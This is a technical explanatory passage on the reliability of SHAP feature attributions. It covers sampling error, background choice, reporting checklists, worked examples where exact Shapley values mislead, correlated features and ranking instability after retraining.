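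BayesSHAP, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021), treats KernelSHAP's regression as a Bayesian model and returns a probability distribution for the SHAP values instead of single estimates. An analyst can draw from this distribution to count how often the third-ranked feature's value exceeds the fourth's, or estimate how many more samples would make the credible intervals narrow enough. The model assumes the regression's residuals are random, normally distributed noise. But KernelSHAP's residuals come from interactions between features and can follow a strong pattern, so the intervals need checking against exact SHAP values on models where those can be computed.

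### Errors outside the interval

An interval calculated with a fixed background measures only the error from sampling coalitions. For the linear credit score discussed earlier, the error bar would be zero, even though the choice of 100 background rows typically shifts the SHAP value of income by 1 point. Drawing new background rows for each batch adds this error to the scatter between batches, provided the final estimate averages all the batches.

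More sampling can't reveal a bias that every batch shares. When Owen sampling uses a coarse grid for $12z_1z_2z_3$, the interval shrinks around the biased value of 4.5 and eventually excludes the correct one. Similarly, if the SHAP library's feature selection leaves a feature out of its ten in every batch, that feature gets a value of zero with no scatter, even if it matters. An interval also can't show whether the value function suits the user's question.

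### What to report

In a 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, which includes stating the choices that define the attribution, such as the value function and the reference data. They argue that it is a fault for a result to depend on the baseline only if the study doesn't name the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. They also link KernelSHAP's instability to sampling choices that studies don't report.

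For a sampled SHAP value, readers need enough detail to repeat the calculation and to judge the error:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Estimator | Method, software version, pairing and feature selection |
| Budget | Coalitions or orders per prediction, and how many coalitions were distinct |
| Stopping | The rule, its tolerance and minimum sample, and whether the run met it or reached its limit |
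| Background | Number of rows, how the study chose them, and whether they changed between runs |
| Seed | The seeds for the coalitions and for the background rows |
| Error | The largest standard error, how the study calculated it, and which sources of error it includes |
| Ties | Neighbouring features whose order the data don't settle |

For the 30-feature model above, a caption could read: "These SHAP values come from permutation sampling with 500 pairs of orders, 100 fixed background rows and seed 7. The largest standard error is 0.004, which doesn't include variation from the choice of background rows. Features 5 and 6 are tied." The chart can also give the two tied features the same rank.

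## Correct Shapley values that still mislead

A SHAP value can be exact and still lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. In one small model, the only feature that can change the prediction on its own has an exact SHAP value of zero. In another, two formulas that always give the same output have opposite explanations. More sampling can't fix either problem, because the values have no sampling error.

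### A decisive feature with a value of zero

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model's inputs are whether the student is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 0 in humanities and sciences, 4 for arts students from non-urban households and 7 for arts students from urban ones.

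For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the model predicts 1. As long as she keeps her honours status, changing her household or subject doesn't alter that prediction. If she loses her honours status, the prediction drops to 0.

There are 12 possible students. With all of them as background rows, the eight coalition values are:

| Features present | Average prediction |
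|---|---|
| none | 1.42 |
| honours | 1 |
| urban | 1.67 |
| sciences | 0.5 |
| honours, urban | 1 |
| honours, sciences | 1 |
| urban, sciences | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 |

The exact Shapley values are 0 for honours, 0.083 for urban and −0.5 for sciences. A bar chart would show her subject as the main reason for the prediction and her honours status as irrelevant.

The value is zero because positive and negative values cancel, which we can see by using one background row at a time. Honours status gets +1 against each of the four non-honours students outside the arts, −1.5 and −2.5 against the two non-honours arts students, and 0 against each of the six honours students, so the average over all 12 is exactly zero. Plotting the values by background row would show this, but the usual chart shows only the average.

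Marques-Silva and Huang then change the predictions for non-honours arts students from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. The values become 0.28 for honours, 0.03 for urban and −0.22 for sciences, so honours now ranks first. The predictions for all honours students and all science students stay the same.

Their criticism depends on a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Here the only such set is {honours}, so household and subject are irrelevant.

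They also checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. None had the complete reversal of the college example, where every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. But three milder mismatches on their list each occurred in more than 55 per cent of the functions, one of them in over 99 per cent. This shows that mismatches are easy to construct, but it's weaker evidence about trained models, since most of these functions are nothing like trained models.

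One might suspect that the problem comes from the jumps between classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to regression models, including Lipschitz-continuous ones, whose output can change only at a limited rate, and models that are differentiable any number of times. The paper's simplest classifier has two binary features, and a polynomial can reproduce its outputs:

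$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 + (1-x_1)(0.8x_2 - 0.6).$$

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and it stays 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, as long as $x_1 = 1$. If both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average output is 0.9 with neither feature present, 1 with only the first, 1.1 with only the second and 1 with both. The exact Shapley values are therefore 0 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, even though the first is relevant and the second irrelevant by the logical definition. This can also happen when the model is smooth.

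### The reply to the critics

The obvious reply is that Shapley values aren't meant to measure this kind of relevance. In the college example, SHAP explains why the prediction is 1 rather than the average of 1.42. The average is that high only because of the arts students, so it makes sense that studying sciences gets a negative value. Relevance instead concerns which facts are enough to guarantee a prediction of 1.

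I think this reply is a correct defence of the mathematics, but it does little to help the person reading the chart. Most people would take a value of zero to mean that honours status made no difference.

The critics have moved towards repairing the definition. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) already acknowledged the objection that Shapley values can be defined in other ways. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function and keep Shapley's rule for dividing the total.

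To see why that can work, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The college student's Shapley values are then 1 for honours and 0 for the other two features. However, these values no longer measure how far the prediction is from the average. A guarantee must also hold for every possible input, including combinations that never occur in practice.

### Two correct answers for correlated features

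The treatment of absent features can change the answer just as much. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, give an example with two features that measure the same thing in different units, such as a price in two currencies. The first is always twice the second, and both have a mean of zero. Two models use them differently:

$$f_1 = 10x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + 19x_2.$$

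Since $x_1 = 2x_2$, both models always output $21x_2$. For the input (2, 1), both predict 21.

| | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, independent replacement | 20 | 1 | (20, 1) |
| $f_2$, independent replacement | 2 | 19 | (2, 19) |
| Either model, conditional | 21 | 21 | (10.5, 10.5) |

Independent replacement, the usual way to use background data, runs the two models on pairs of prices that can't both be right, and the models disagree on those pairs. The conditional version uses the fact that one price determines the other, so either price alone gives the full prediction.

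Zhao and colleagues call the first two answers errors because they want explanations to reflect the information in the data. For someone debugging a data pipeline, (20, 1) may be the better answer. If the column for the first currency breaks and starts delivering zeros, the output of $f_1$ falls by 20 and that of $f_2$ by only 2.

As in Chen and colleagues' linear model, the conditional version can also credit a feature that the model never uses. Bucur (2025) analyzes a model $\beta x_2$ with an unused feature $x_1$ that predicts $x_2$, so that the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. With $\beta = 10$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and both features equal to 1, independent replacement gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ credits of (0, 10), and the conditional version gives (4, 6). If $x_1$ is a cause of $x_2$, one can also count only the order in which $x_1$ joins first, which gives (8, 2). All three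 explanations add up to 10. The appropriate one depends on whether the user is asking about the model's formula, the information in the features or their causes, and taking more samples cannot settle that choice.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues split the error into two parts. *Observation bias* comes from having too few rows to learn how the features depend on each other. *Structural bias* comes from wrong assumptions about that dependence, and would remain even with unlimited rows.

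One example of observation bias is the model $10x_2$ with two independent features and 100 rows of data, one of which is an outlier at (5, 1). The method estimates the average output given $x_1 = 5$ by averaging over the rows with that value. The outlier is the only such row, so the estimate is 10 instead of 0, and the first feature gets a Shapley value of about 5 even though the model doesn't use it. Pooling similar rows would reduce this error, but pooling too widely introduces structural bias.

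Neither part includes the error from sampling coalitions. Adding it gives three terms:

$$\hat\phi - \phi^* = \underbrace{\hat\phi - \phi(\hat v_N)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\phi(\hat v_N) - \phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty) - \phi(v^*)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimate and $\phi^*$ contains the Shapley values of the intended value function $v^*$. The software instead uses $\hat v_N$, which it builds from $N$ rows. With unlimited rows, $\hat v_N$ would become $\hat v_\infty$. A larger coalition budget shrinks only the first term.

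*Explainability is Not a Game* claims that, for larger classifiers, the output of tools like SHAP has close to no correlation with exact scores. The paper's exact scores give every possible input equal weight, whereas the SHAP library averages over the background rows the user supplies. If the comparison mixed the two, the low correlation would partly reflect different definitions rather than sampling error.

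### When retraining changes the ranking

If someone trains a model twice, the first run could produce Zhao's formula $f_1$ and the second could produce $f_2$. The most important feature would then change, although every prediction would stay the same.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as their mean absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

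- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides the order of every pair, without ties.

The theorem's premise is that for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The proof is that a complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. At least one model has the opposite order, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

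Because stability is defined so strictly, the contradiction follows almost immediately from the premise, and its practical importance depends on how often that premise holds. Caraker and colleagues prove that it holds when the features play symmetric roles and training is random and treats them alike. Correlation alone isn't enough. In their tests on Lending Club loans, the correlated features differed clearly in importance and no pair was unstable.

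On a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent across 50 boosted-tree models, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. TreeSHAP calculated the values without sampling coalitions, so sampling error did not cause the flips. Some of the instability across the dataset came from using a different test set for each model. When every model used the same test set, the number of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10 per cent fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

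A control experiment with neural networks separates the effect of retraining the model from that of rerunning the explainer. Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times with KernelSHAP, drawing new background rows each time. With 50 rows, 47 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows only 18 were. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs were unstable. The two tumour measurements never changed places across the KernelSHAP reruns, but had a flip rate of 40 per cent across the retrained networks.

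These are rankings of overall importance. For single predictions, as Hwang and colleagues found, rerunning the explainer can matter more than retraining.

Switching to conditional SHAP avoids the conflict between $f_1$ and $f_2$, but only by producing a tie, which gives up completeness. Caraker and colleagues prove that when the correlation is high but not perfect, conditional rankings can still flip if the features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiments don't really test this, because they used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which they admit is not an exact conditional method.

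The study's proposed remedy is to average the importance values over many trained models. For the two tumour measurements, averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 30 per cent. With 50 models the flip rate was zero, but the study had only 50 models, so there was only one such average. An averaged ranking also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a rejected loan applicant needs to know why one particular model rejected them. For that purpose, a change in the ranking after retraining is not an error.

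### Finding the cause of an odd result

Rerunning the explanation with a new seed and many more samples can show whether sampling is to blame. This test requires the same saved model, input, background rows and treatment of absent features, with feature selection turned off and an unbiased estimator such as permutation sampling. If the odd result stays and its error bar shrinks, the cause is the model or the way the Shapley values are defined.

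Suppose the estimated SHAP value for an applicant's number of phone lines in a credit model is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.04 after 100 pairs of feature orders. With 1,600 pairs, the standard error should fall to about 0.01. If the new estimate is 0.01, the first one was probably noise. If it is 0.07, the Shapley value really is about that large under the chosen value function, however strange it looks. If there are few enough features, evaluating every coalition gives the exact value.

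Once sampling error is small, the remaining causes can be tested one at a time:

| Change | Keep fixed | Cause, if the odd result disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Many more coalitions | Model and value function | Sampling error |
| More background rows from the same population | Model and treatment of absent features | Too small a background sample |
| A different comparison group, or conditional replacement | Model | The definition of the value function |
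| A retrained model | Value function | The way this particular model uses its features |

In the college example, evaluating all eight coalitions still gives honours status a value of zero, and the background already contains every possible student. Comparing the student only with other science students changes the values to 0.5 for honours status and 0 for the other two features, so the comparison group caused the original zero.
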